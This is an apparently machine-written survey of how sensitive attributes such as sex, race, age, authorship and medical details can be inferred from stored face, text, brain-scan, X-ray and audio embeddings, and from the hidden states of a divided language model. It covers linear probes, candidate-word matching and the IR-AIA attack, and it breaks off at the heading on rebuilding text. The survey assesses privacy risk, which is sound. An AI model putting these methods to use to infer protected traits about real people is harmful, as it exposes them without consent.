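# Interpretability tools and the extraction of sensitive attributes from stored embeddings

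## Embeddings, where they are stored and who could read them

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a trained neural network, called an encoder, computes from an input such as a photograph, a sentence or an X-ray, so that similar inputs get similar lists. Many systems store embeddings instead of the original inputs. This can still compromise privacy, because embeddings usually carry more information than their intended use requires, even though nobody can see a face in the numbers. An embedding meant only to recognise a person may also reveal that person's sex, approximate age or ethnicity. Ordinary statistical methods can already extract such attributes. Interpretability research, which studies what the numbers inside neural networks represent, has produced tools that might extract them better, or might let someone alter them in a stored embedding. How much difference these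 tools make depends on who holds the embeddings and what else that person has.

A face encoder that produced only three numbers per photograph might turn two photographs of one woman into (2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 1), and a photograph of a man into (−2, 2, 1). The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, which multiplies two lists position by position, adds up the products, and divides the total by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is 3 for all three lists here. The woman's two photographs score (4 + 2 + 2) / 9, or about 0.89, while her first photograph and the man's score (−4 + 2 + 2) / 9, or 0. Scores range from 1, for lists that point the same way, to −1, for lists that point in opposite directions. A face matcher accepts any pair that scores above a chosen threshold.

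Real embeddings are long lists of numbers. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) used commercial text encoders from OpenAI and Mistral, which return lists of 1,536 and 1,024 numbers respectively.

### Why systems keep them

Face recognition is the clearest example. The system stores one embedding, called a template, for each enrolled person and compares it with a new one when it checks someone's identity. Templates are small and quick to compare, but they also contain a good deal of information about appearance besides identity, as *SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026) points out.

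Document search works much the same way. The encoder turns each passage into a vector (another word for such a list), and a vector database stores it. When a user types a question, the encoder embeds that too, an index finds the nearest stored vectors, and the database fetches the records they belong to. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes systems built to hold millions to billions of embeddings. Chatbots that look things up before answering depend on such databases, as do many recommendation systems. Elaasar and Lopes note that people who deploy these systems often assume embeddings are inherently private because they keep the meaning and lose the wording. Some organisations store only embeddings to comply with a policy of keeping as little personal data as possible.

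A research group that wants to train a classifier on another hospital's chest X-rays can often use embeddings instead of the images. The embeddings take less storage and bandwidth, and they spare the group most of the computing. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an arrangement in which a custodian keeps the X-rays and gives recipients only the embeddings, for one authorised task such as detecting a collapsed lung.

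### Why training leaves other information in

Training adjusts an encoder's weights to lower the training objective, a score that measures how badly the encoder does its task. For a face encoder, the objective falls when embeddings of the same person's photographs are close together and embeddings of different people's photographs are far apart. A person's sex hardly varies from one photograph to the next and differs between many pairs of strangers, so numbers that track sex help with the task, and no term in the objective rewards removing them. The same applies to any attribute that correlates with the target or helps to tell inputs apart. Even information that makes face matching harder can remain in the embeddings. Earlier work that Todorov and colleagues review found directions in face templates for pose, lighting and expression.

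Many text encoders learn from pairs of sentences that occur near each other. The training objective pulls the embeddings of each pair together and pushes those of randomly chosen sentences away. Neighbouring sentences usually have the same author, so Song and Raghunathan (2020) argue in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* that this training tends to group sentences by author, even though authorship is not part of the objective.

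An embedding can reveal a sensitive attribute even if that attribute isn't correlated with what the network was trained to predict. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained small networks to tell men's faces from women's in a dataset where sex and race had almost no statistical association (0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1). In one version, every training face was of the same race. A second classifier, given only the numbers from the network's last internal layer, still picked the correct race out of four about 61% to 62% of the time, compared with 42.5% for always guessing the most common race. The images were only 50 pixels square and the networks were simple by present standards, so these percentages are a poor guide to how much a modern encoder would reveal. But a network trained on faces of only one race could hardly have learned to use race as a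 shortcut for predicting sex. It had learned general facts about faces, which the second classifier could use to infer race.

### What counts as a successful inference

Attribute inference means predicting a fact about a person from an embedding made for another purpose. In the standard method, the attacker collects examples whose attribute is known, obtains their embeddings, trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the pairs, and applies it to the embeddings of interest. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. With weights 1, 0 and 0.5, the three invented photographs above score 3, 2.5 and −1.5, and a threshold of zero separates the woman from the man.

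Attribute extraction is easily confused with two related attacks: inversion, which reconstructs the original text, image or sound, and membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The risk of membership inference does not necessarily depend on how strongly an embedding encodes sensitive attributes. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, measured demographic encoding and membership risk in chest X-ray encoders. How clearly the embeddings encoded a patient's sex, race or age had almost no relation to whether classifiers trained on them revealed that the patient was in the training set. Removing the demographic information that a linear probe could read did not change the membership risk.

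It is easy to misjudge whether an inference succeeded. In an invented example, embeddings from 1,000 patients are released for detecting collapsed lungs, with the diagnoses attached. The sensitive attribute, borrowed from He and colleagues, is whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past invasive treatment. Of the 200 patients with a collapsed lung, 160 had a tube, as did 40 of the other 800.

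If 80% of patients have no tube, someone who answers "no tube" for everyone is right 80% of the time without being able to tell the two groups apart. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class, would be 50% here, because the answer is right for all the patients without tubes and none of those with them. Another common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, however rare the attribute is.

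If the attacker reads the diagnoses instead of the embeddings and answers "tube" for every patient with a collapsed lung, plain accuracy rises to 92%. The attacker is right about 80% of the patients with tubes and 95% of those without, so balanced accuracy is 87.5% and the AUROC is 0.875. These are respectable results for an attack.

Guessing an attribute from facts already known or permitted is called imputation. If a probe on the same embeddings reached 0.87, it might only have detected the lung condition. To measure what the embedding itself reveals, one has to compare patients who share a diagnosis and test whether the probe can still predict which of them had a tube. He and colleagues call this remaining signal conditional leakage.

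Published attacks have failed this kind of comparison. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) re-ran several attacks that use a trained model to infer the sex, race or ethnicity of people in its training data. In three of four settings, always guessing the most common value did better than three of the attacks. The one attack that consistently did better than this guess used the same correlations as imputation and scored about as well as imputation did.

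### What an attacker may hold

A result about attribute inference means little unless the reader knows what the attacker had to start with. These are the most important things an attacker might have, and an attacker may have more than one.

| The attacker has | What that permits |
|---|---|
| The stored vectors alone | Comparing records with one another to see who resembles whom, with no key to what the resemblance consists of |
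| The vectors and the encoder, as a copy or as a service that accepts queries | Embedding any input of the attacker's choosing and comparing it with the stored vectors |
| The vectors and labelled examples | Training a probe for the labelled attribute |
| Permission to write to the store | Adding or altering entries, sometimes without being able to read any |

Access to the encoder matters so much because it lets an attacker turn ordinary data into data for an attack. For example, an attacker can run a public collection of face photographs labelled by age through the encoder that produced the stored vectors, and so obtain embeddings labelled by age. Without the encoder, the photographs are no use for interpreting those vectors. A full copy of the network, with its weights, allows more than a query service does, but a query service is enough for this purpose, and anyone can buy access to one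 for a commercial text encoder. Elaasar and Lopes assume an attacker who has stolen vectors and a customer's access to the encoder.

An attacker may also have labels for some of the people whose embeddings are stored. He and colleagues give the example of a hospital that takes part in a study and knows from its own clinical records which of its patients had chest tubes. The hospital can train a probe on the released embeddings of those patients and apply it to everyone else's without using an encoder.

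Readers can easily overlook how many labelled examples the attacker has in each study. Song and Shmatikov gave their attacker a labelled set half the size of the original training data. Song and Raghunathan allowed 10 to 50 labelled examples per class because, they argued, with plenty of labels the task becomes ordinary supervised learning and is hardly an attack.

Permission to write to a vector database is separate from permission to read it. Li and colleagues rank attackers who might plant entries in a database by how much they can access: all of the stored vectors, some of them, only the same encoder, or neither the vectors nor the encoder. In the last case, the attacker tampers with a public dataset of precomputed embeddings and waits for someone to download it.

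### Who that might be

The most obvious person who might read stored embeddings is a thief, and some databases are left unprotected. The security firm UpGuard surveyed 406 databases that ran Chroma, a popular vector store, and were open to the internet without a password. Orca Security, which sells a product for finding such exposures, reports open stores containing medical records and facial recognition records tied to employee profiles. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in a list of security risks for language-model applications, lists unauthorised access as a common example.

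Often, though, a thief does not need the embeddings. Orca found that these databases keep the original content next to the vectors. UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us* describes one, left open by a small Russian chatbot service until May 2025, that held the text of the documents. Someone who can read a medical record has no reason to infer the illness from its embedding, so attribute inference matters where the original is missing or better protected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that access controls on a text do not protect its vector, which needs its own controls.

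The curious recipient is a clearer case. A research partner who receives X-ray embeddings holds them lawfully, does not have the images, and may well know the encoder, since the custodian in He and colleagues' setting uses a public one. Anything the embeddings reveal beyond the agreed task therefore adds to what that partner could find out.

Among insiders, a database administrator may be able to read everything, including the originals, while an employee of the company that hosts an encrypted store sees far less. *More Than You Expect!* (2026), a study of encrypted vector search, considers an observer of the second kind, who cannot read vectors, queries or records and sees only which record identifiers each query returns. It describes how that observer, with limited outside knowledge, can still work out the categories of records and queries by noticing which records are repeatedly returned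 together.

The operator can also extract sensitive attributes without an attack, simply by using the data for a new purpose, because it already has the vectors, the encoder and often the labels. In its case against Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app called Ever, the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, proposed an order to delete all facial recognition data derived from the photographs of users who had not consented to face recognition. According to the law firm Weil's summary, the final order expressly names face embeddings and defines them to include a numeric vector derived from an image of someone's face, so deleting only the photographs would not have been enough.

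### What a new tool has to add

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that represents an embedding as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature is a direction in embedding space, and the network assigns it a number for how strongly it is present. Some features match things people can name, such as a beard.

Steering changes an embedding by adding or subtracting a chosen direction. Todorov and colleagues steer face templates by adding a feature's direction and then rescaling the result to the standard length. This shifts a template towards a bearded face, for example, without editing a photograph.

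Either tool should be judged by how much it adds to what the same attacker could already do. Jayaraman and Evans measure an attack's advantage this way, as its accuracy with access to the trained model minus the accuracy available without it. In their results, the advantage depended on how much data the attacker already had. They had each method pick the 100 people most likely to be Hispanic from a set of Texas hospital records. For an attacker who already had 5,000 records from the same population, imputation was right about 62 times and an attack on the model's internals about 64, a difference well within the noise. For an attacker with 50 records, imputation was right 24 times and the attack on the internals 50.

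The comparison therefore has to give both methods the same vectors, encoder access and labels, and the older method has to be a good one. Song and Shmatikov recovered far more from supposedly protected representations than an earlier evaluation had, which they attributed to the earlier evaluation's weaker classifier. A new tool would look impressive against a baseline like that. For steering, the comparison is with an attacker who edits the photograph and runs it through the encoder again, or who overwrites the stored template with another. A new tool could also be useful without being more accurate. A sparse autoencoder that only equalled an ordinary probe would still add something if it needed ten labels where the probe needed five hundred, or if it revealed an attribute the attacker had not thought to look for.

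## Sensitive attributes recovered with ordinary classifiers

The labelled probe is the older method that any interpretability tool has to beat. It takes little skill or computing power, and researchers have used it successfully on embeddings of faces, sentences, brain scans, chest X-rays and everyday sounds. The published scores need careful reading because they depend on which people the researchers tested, how clean the labels were, and how well someone could have guessed the attribute without the embedding.

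### How the attack works

Song and Raghunathan write the attack outlined earlier as an algorithm of a few lines. The attacker runs labelled inputs through the encoder that produced the stored vectors, trains a classifier on the resulting embeddings, and applies it to the stored vectors. They never need the original inputs behind those vectors.

The usual linear probe is logistic regression. For an embedding with numbers x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, it computes a score

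s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and turns the score into a probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

The attacker only has to learn the weights w and the constant b. With weights of 1, 0 and 0.5 and b = 0, the three invented photographs from the previous section score 3, 2.5 and −1.5. The probe therefore gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.92 that the woman's two photographs show a woman, and 0.18 that the man's photograph does.

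Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which is −log p for an example that has the attribute and −log(1 − p) for one that lacks it. The man's photograph lacks the attribute, and its loss here is 0.20. If the probe had given it a probability of 0.9, its loss would have been 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. For an attribute with several possible values, the probe learns one set of weights for each value and picks the value with the highest score.

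A probe trained on embeddings of 1,000 numbers has so many weights that it can fit almost any 50 labelled examples perfectly, even with shuffled labels. Its score therefore means little unless it is measured on examples the probe did not train on, which for most attributes must come from different people. Attackers usually add a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.

A linear probe relies on a weighted sum, so it would miss an attribute that showed up only as two numbers having the same sign. A small neural network could find it, as could a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. This advantage seems to matter little on embeddings that nobody has tried to protect. Askari and Golnari ran linear and neural-network probes for age, race and sex on two chest X-ray encoders. The neural network beat the linear probe by more than 0.03 in AUROC in only one of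 the six comparisons.

### Faces

In *SensitiveNets*, Morales, Fierrez and colleagues (2019) measured how well classifiers could recover sex and ethnicity from face embeddings before trying to remove that information. The encoder had been trained only to recognise people. They trained the classifiers on 9,000 photographs and tested them on 1,800 photographs of other people. The best classifier identified sex with 97.7% accuracy and ethnicity, from three groups, with 98.8% accuracy. Two other standard classifiers came within three percentage points of it. Both attributes were still easy to classify from a tenth of the embedding's numbers, so an attacker would not need the whole vector.

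The dataset has equal numbers of each combination of sex and ethnic group, which keeps a probe from using one to guess the other. But the researchers chose very broad ethnic groups to make the differences as large as possible. One group includes both people with origins in Sub-Saharan Africa and people with origins in India. Finer categories would probably be harder to tell apart.

In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) tested 113 attributes, going well beyond demographics. They took 40 from CelebA, which has more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, and 73 from LFW, which has about 13,000 photographs. For each of two encoders, FaceNet and ArcFace, they trained a network on 70% of the people and tested it on the other 30%. To measure the reliability of each prediction, they ran the network 100 times on the same embedding with random parts of the network switched off.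 They counted a prediction as reliable if the network gave it a high probability and the runs agreed.

They called an attribute easily predictable if balanced accuracy was above 90% on all the test photographs, and predictable if it passed 90% only on the half of the answers that the network was surest of. By this standard 39 attributes were easily predictable, 35 were predictable and 39 were hardly predictable. These are some of the results for FaceNet on CelebA:

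| Attribute | Balanced accuracy, all answers | Surest half |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Eyeglasses | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Bald | 95.7% | 100.0% |
| Wearing lipstick | 92.8% | 99.4% |
| Young | 85.5% | 96.4% |
| Smiling | 80.1% | 92.9% |
| Pointy nose | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Oval face | 63.4% | 70.8% |

The right-hand column matters to an attacker who doesn't need an answer about everyone and can act only on the confident ones.

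The count of 113 is somewhat generous. Several attributes, including sex, baldness and glasses, are counted twice because they are in both collections. The grades are also based on the encoder that revealed more. On CelebA, 13 attributes passed 90% with FaceNet and 10 with ArcFace. The LFW labels came from another classifier, and the researchers discarded about half of them as ambiguous, which left the clearer cases. Fifteen of the LFW attributes had so few examples either with or without the attribute, such as ten goatees in the test set, that the researchers marked the results as unreliable.

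Some of the LFW results probably understate how much the embeddings reveal. For the label "Black", balanced accuracy was 95.3% with FaceNet but 63.2% with ArcFace, and for "White" it was 97.4% and 73.6%. Terhörst and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the small amount of training data, and expect that more could be recovered from ArcFace embeddings with a larger set. The results on CelebA, which has far more photographs, support this explanation. The ArcFace probe identified men and women there with 98.4% balanced accuracy, compared with 83.9% on LFW.

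Overlap between the attributes is a bigger difficulty. Most of the men in CelebA wear no lipstick, earrings or make-up. Suppose a collection held 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 800 of the women and none of the men wore lipstick. A probe that detected only sex, and predicted lipstick for every woman, would correctly classify all 800 wearers and 1,000 of the 1,200 non-wearers. Its balanced accuracy would be 91.7%, enough to make lipstick "easily predictable" even though the probe hadn't detected any. The study reports these correlations but doesn't correct for them, so the number of separate facts that the embeddings reveal is probably well below 74.

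*Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) examines the geometry of the embeddings instead of training a classifier. It covers the 40 CelebA attributes, 1,965 people and five encoders. For each attribute, it compares the distances between people who share the attribute with the distances between people who differ on it. The statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The distributions differed for a large majority of the attributes, but the statistic was always well below 1, so no attribute split the embeddings into separate clusters.

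A probe can tell men from women almost perfectly even if the two do not form separate clusters, because distance adds up differences over all of the embedding's numbers, whereas a probe can give more weight to the informative ones. For example, an embedding might have 512 numbers, one of which is +1 for women and −1 for men, while the other 511 vary randomly between people, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two people averages 1,022 if they are of the same sex and 1,026 if they are not, but it varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 64. This variation would hide the difference between the sexes almost completely, yet a probe that put all its weight on the one informative number would classify everyone correctly.

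Leroy and colleagues also found that the attributes with the largest effect on distances tend to be those that stay the same across one person's photographs. This helps explain a result that surprised Terhörst and colleagues, who had expected a recognition system to ignore changeable attributes like hair and beards but found them among the easiest to predict. Baldness can change over a lifetime, but it hardly varies within a celebrity's photographs. Smiles do vary, and the probes did worse on them. Glasses and hats don't fit this explanation, since people take them off and the probes still detected them very well. The low scores for noses and face shapes may have more to do with the labels than the embeddings, because two people could easily disagree about whether a nose is pointy.

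Leroy and colleagues also generated pictures of 40 invented people, changed one property at a time, and checked whether the change moved neighbouring embeddings in the same direction. Changes in age and head angle did so most consistently, and changes in lighting and contrast least. A linear probe needs a consistent direction, but this test only compared pictures of the same person.

### Text

Song and Raghunathan tried to work out who had written a single sentence from a book. They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author, with 100 to 800 authors to choose from. They counted an answer as correct if the right author was among the classifier's top five, which would happen by chance 5% of the time with 100 authors and 0.6% with 800. Embeddings from encoders trained on neighbouring sentences did 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier authorship methods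 and other kinds of embedding.

The baseline classifier, which read the sentences themselves, did worst in every setting. An embedding can't contain more information about the author than the sentence it came from, but the encoder had already learned from 40 million sentences which ones tend to go together. A classifier trained from scratch can't learn that from 50 examples, so with few labels, sensitive attributes were easier to recover from the embeddings than from the sentences.

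Authorship tests have to use the same authors in training and testing, so the two sets should differ in subject matter. The study kept the labelled and target sentences apart but does not describe separating them by book, so a classifier could have learned to recognise characters' names. An attacker matching someone's public posts to their private messages would have fewer such clues. The encoders also date from 2020 or earlier, so the results are better evidence that the attack works than of how well it would work on a current encoder.

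### Brain scans and chest X-rays

*Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a hospital releases embeddings of its scans but not the scans themselves. The attacker has the embeddings, the public encoder and some labelled scans from elsewhere. The researchers trained random forests to predict patients' recorded sex from the embeddings of five encoders, and never put scans of one patient in both the training and the test set. The scans came from two collections, OASIS-2 (150 people) and MIRIAD (69 people), which both include people with and without Alzheimer's disease. The researchers then trained on one collection and tested on the other. The table gives balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5.

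| Encoder | Within OASIS-2 | Within MIRIAD | Trained on OASIS-2, tested on MIRIAD | Trained on MIRIAD, tested on OASIS-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| DINO-ViT | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

How much an embedding reveals depends on the encoder, and medical encoders don't necessarily reveal more. DINO-ViT, which was trained on ordinary photographs, revealed more than two of the three encoders trained on brain scans did. AnatCL revealed the least about sex but made it easiest to match two scans of the same patient, so a hospital can't rank encoders by a single privacy score.

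The last two columns are closer to the attack the researchers describe, because an attacker's own scans would normally come from another hospital with different machines. Only the SAM-Med3D probe transferred well. For the other four encoders, an attacker could expect the scores within one collection if they had labelled scans from the same source.

The drop may also exaggerate how safe those four are. When the 3D-Neuro-SimCLR probe moved from OASIS-2 to MIRIAD, it scored the same as a probe that gives every scan the same answer. This can happen if the new scanner shifts all the scores in one direction, even when men's and women's scores still differ. An attacker who knew that about half the patients were women could correct for the shift by moving the threshold. The AUROC would show whether this works, because it depends only on how the probe ranks the scans, but Bajar and colleagues report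 only balanced accuracy and precision.

Their collections are also small. MIRIAD has 708 scans, but they come from only 69 people, and repeated scans of one brain add little evidence about how the sexes differ. Askari and Golnari studied chest X-rays from 15,000 patients in each of two datasets. They averaged each patient's embeddings and tested linear probes on patients left out of the training. On the CheXpert dataset, AUROC across three encoders ranged from 0.89 to 1.00 for sex, 0.78 to 0.90 for age group and 0.68 to 0.78 for race. Clinicians cannot tell race from a chest X-ray, so even the weakest race probe extracted information that a doctor would miss. RAD-DINO, the encoder whose embeddings revealed the most, had CheXpert images in its training data, which may have raised its scores.

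### Sounds

Smart speakers and wearable devices can detect alarms, coughs or breaking glass by turning sound into embeddings and sending those to a server. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (Chhaglani, 2026) tested whether such embeddings also reveal who is speaking nearby. The study used 100 two-second speech clips from five people. It trained a logistic regression probe on one clip per person, then measured how well the probe identified the speaker in other clips. Balanced accuracy was 0.43 for the encoder YAMNet, 0.51 for AST, 0.52 for PANNs and 0.72 for CLAP, compared with 0.20 for guessing.

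Five speakers are too few to show how well the attack would work on a household or a city. Each volunteer's clips probably share a microphone and a room, so the probe may have used the recording conditions as well as the voice. Chhaglani notes that the differences between the middle encoders are small compared with the variation between runs.

The gender results are even weaker evidence. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.73 for YAMNet to 1.00 for CLAP, but the study split the data by clip, so the same speakers could be in both training and testing. There were only three men and two women, so a probe that recognises the five voices can classify gender correctly without having learned how men's and women's voices differ. Chhaglani says the result does not extend to unseen speakers.

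### What a high score leaves open

The studies differ most in whether they tested their probes on new people.

| Study | Attribute | Same people in training and testing? | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morales and colleagues | Sex, ethnic group | No | Guessing |
| Terhörst and colleagues | 113 facial attributes | No | Guessing |
| Song and Raghunathan | Author | Yes, necessarily | A classifier on the raw sentences |
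| Bajar and colleagues | Sex | No | Guessing |
| Askari and Golnari | Age, race, sex | No | Guessing |
| Chhaglani | Speaker, gender | Yes for speaker, possibly for gender | Guessing |

None of them compares its probe with imputation. The highest scores are still strong evidence that the embedding carries the attribute, because a list of chest diagnoses could not plausibly predict sex with an AUROC close to 1. Middling scores are weaker evidence. Age correlates with many illnesses, so the diagnoses alone could account for part of an AUROC of 0.78 for age group. Without the comparison, it is also unclear how much an attacker gains from the embedding. If a company stores names next to its face templates, an attacker can already infer most people's sex from the names, so even an accurate probe would add little.

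A probe with high balanced accuracy can still be wrong about most of the people it flags as having an attribute. If 20 people in 1,000 have the attribute, and the probe is right about 90% of those who have it and 90% of those who don't, it flags 18 of the 20 along with 98 of the other 980. Only about one in six of the flagged people has the attribute. An attacker can improve on this by keeping only the most confident predictions, but rare illnesses are much harder to infer about a named person than sex is.

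Terhörst and colleagues point out that a probe can fail because the pattern is too complicated for it or because it had too few examples, so a low score does not prove that the embeddings are safe. A high score shows that someone else could recover the attribute, but not that the encoder relies on it for its own task.

### Encoding an attribute and exposing training membership

In chest X-ray encoders, Askari and Golnari found almost no link between how much an embedding reveals about a patient's age and sex and how easily the patient can be identified as someone whose scans helped to train a model. They measured this second leak in a diagnostic classifier trained on embeddings. The attacker already has a patient's record and tries to tell whether the classifier was trained on it. This may be possible because classifiers tend to be more confident about records they have trained on.

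The researchers trained 200 diagnostic classifiers, each on a random half of 10,500 patients, so that every patient was in the training data of exactly 100. For each X-ray, they compared how confidently correct those 100 classifiers were with how confidently correct the other 100 were. If the two sets of scores have means m₁ and m₀ and variances v₁ and v₀, the X-ray's vulnerability is

Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(v₁ + v₀)),

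where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For normally distributed scores, this is the chance that a classifier that trained on the X-ray scores higher on it than one that did not. With means of 2 and 1 and variances of 1, it is 0.76, and 0.5 means no leak. Each patient's vulnerability is that of their most exposed X-ray.

The researchers used a linear probe to measure how strongly the embedding encoded a patient's sex, race or age group. The measure was the probability the probe gave to the patient's true group, adjusted for how common that group was. They then calculated the rank correlation between encoding and vulnerability, controlling for the number of X-rays, the number of findings, the size of the patient's group and how unusual the embedding was.

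A correlation that isn't statistically significant may still be real, so the researchers used equivalence tests, which check whether any link is too small to matter. A test passed if the whole 95% confidence interval for the correlation lay between −0.1 and 0.1, and if encoding explained less than 1% of the variation in vulnerability beyond the other factors, even at the upper end of that estimate's interval. They ran 72 tests on CheXpert, covering three attributes, three encoders, several sizes of classifier and repeated random splits. All 72 passed, and every correlation was between −0.035 and 0.035.

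The 72 tests all use the same sample of patients, so they are much weaker evidence than 72 independent tests would be. On the second dataset, NIH ChestX-ray14, 22 of 28 tests met the correlation limit. The six failures all involved age in the largest classifiers after the longest training, and in each one, patients whose age was easier to read were slightly less vulnerable.

The size of the classifier and the length of its training mattered far more. On RAD-DINO embeddings, the membership attack had an AUROC of 0.694 against a linear classifier. The AUROC against a network with 512 hidden units was also 0.694 after five passes through the training data, but it was 0.907 after thirty, and the extra training did not improve the network's diagnoses. Patients with many findings, rare findings or few similar patients near them were also more exposed, although these traits left most of the variation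 between patients unexplained.

Across encoders, the two risks did go together. RAD-DINO encoded demographics most strongly and leaked membership most, DINOv2 came second on both, and BiomedCLIP came last. With only three encoders, this could be a coincidence, or richer embeddings might increase both risks. The 72 tests compare patients within one encoder, so they cannot rule out that choosing an encoder that encodes demographics more strongly also makes membership easier to detect.

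## Attacks that need no labelled embeddings

An attacker without labelled examples cannot train a probe but can extract an attribute in two other ways. One is to embed a list of candidate answers, such as "nurse" and "plumber", and pick the one whose embedding is closest to the stored vector. The other is to reconstruct the original text or face from its embedding and infer the attribute from the result. Neither method uses an interpretability tool, so a sparse autoencoder that finds attributes without labels has to beat both of them as well as the probe.

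### Matching candidate answers

Text encoders give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings, including single words. Suppose an encoder turns a stored sentence about someone's working day into (2, 1, 2), the word "nurse" into (1, 2, 2) and the word "plumber" into (2, 2, −1). The sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with "nurse" and 0.44 with "plumber", so the attacker guesses that the person is a nurse. The attacker needs the stored vector, permission to query the encoder, and a list of candidate words that includes the right answer. Embedding another word takes almost no compute, so the attacker can also test nationalities and illnesses, whereas a probe would need new labelled examples for each.

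In *Understanding Privacy Risks of Embeddings Induced by Large Language Models*, Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2024) tested matching on biographies, medical notes and legal texts. They also considered an encoder that rejects inputs of one or two words, a restriction a provider might impose to make its model harder to copy. The attacker then has to train a language model to reconstruct texts from their embeddings, using public texts and the embeddings the encoder returns for them. A second encoder, which accepts short inputs, embeds both the reconstruction and the candidates.

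The table shows how often each method picked the right value for embeddings from the encoder BGE-Large-en. The reconstructions come from GPT-2 XL, a language model the researchers had fine-tuned on Wikipedia sentences.

| Attribute | Source and average length | Matching the embedding | Matching the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Wikipedia biographies, 22 words | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Occupation | Wikipedia biographies, 22 words | 0.95 | 0.92 |
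| Date of birth | Wikipedia biographies, 22 words | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Patient's disposition | Emergency triage notes, 54 words | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Blood pressure | Emergency triage notes, 54 words | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Legal term | EU legal texts, 119 words | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Criminal charge | US criminal cases, 181 words | 0.72 | 0.53 |

These accuracies depend on the number of candidates. A score of 0.54 for disposition would be barely better than chance if there were only two possible outcomes. The biographies are also an easy case, because the opening of a Wikipedia biography usually states the person's nationality and occupation. The high scores show that an embedding preserves explicit statements, but they are poor evidence that matching would detect something the text only implies.

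Direct matching did better than reconstruction on every attribute, and the gap was widest on the legal texts. The length of those texts is one likely reason. In a separate test, a standard measure of word overlap between the reconstruction and the original fell by more than 43% when the texts grew from 20 words to 80. The legal texts were also less like the Wikipedia sentences the language model had learned from. If the encoder accepts short inputs, an attacker who already knows what to look for seems to gain nothing by reconstructing the text first.

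Matching works only if the attribute can be put into words and the encoder accepts words. Song and Raghunathan's probe, trained on labelled sentences, could identify a sentence's author, but no word describes one person's style well enough to match against. Most face encoders take only photographs, so an attacker looking for beards would have to embed pictures of bearded people, which are labelled examples.

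### Matching inside a divided language model

Some systems divide a large language model among several computers, each of which runs a few of its layers. The computers pass on hidden states instead of the user's prompt. A hidden state is a list of numbers for one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations* (Lyu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who runs one of these computers and sees the hidden states during normal operation. The attacker also needs a list of candidate words and enough queries to the model to get those words' hidden states at the same layer, but doesn't need labelled prompts.

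Plain cosine similarity works badly here. At many layers, a few directions dominate every hidden state, so all tokens look alike whatever they mean. The attack, called IR-AIA, finds the dominant directions in the prompt's hidden states and subtracts them one at a time until the remaining variation is spread widely enough. Its measure of spread is

((Σλ)² / Σλ² − 1) / (d − 1),

where d is the number of entries in each hidden state and the λs are the amounts of variation along its d main directions. The measure is 0 if all the variation lies along one direction and 1 if it is equal along all of them. With four directions and variations of 97, 1, 1 and 1, it is 0.02. Subtracting the first direction leaves 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the measure rises to 0.67.

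The second correction handles words that the model splits into several tokens. GPT-2 and Qwen models split "Amoxicillin" into "Am", "oxic" and "illin", none of which means the drug. IR-AIA averages the hidden states of a candidate's tokens and compares the result with the average for every run of equally many tokens in the prompt. The highest similarity is the candidate's score, and IR-AIA picks the candidate with the highest score.

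Lyu and colleagues tested this on prescription records that each contained one of ten drug names, and on airline reviews that each listed the reviewer's country, also one of ten. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. On a 36-layer GPT model, the attack named the right drug for 99.7% of records at layer 30 and the right country for 98.0% of reviews at layer 6. Accuracy depended heavily on the layer. On a Qwen model, the attack named the right country for 80.8% of reviews at layer 6 but only 23.2% at layer 18. Without the first correction, accuracy fell to between 10% and 15% in all six settings tested. Without the second, accuracy on drug names fell from 93.7% to 51.6% on a smaller GPT model, but accuracy on countries barely fell.

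The attack's task is easier than it seems from these percentages, because the records contain the drug or country as a field and the attack only has to detect which of ten words is present. It also always outputs one of the ten, even for a prompt that contains none of them.

A vector database is harder to attack because it usually holds one vector for a whole passage, with no separate tokens to search through. The first correction might still work, since someone with many stored vectors could look for directions that dominate all of them, but Lyu and colleagues do not test this.

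### Rebuilding the text

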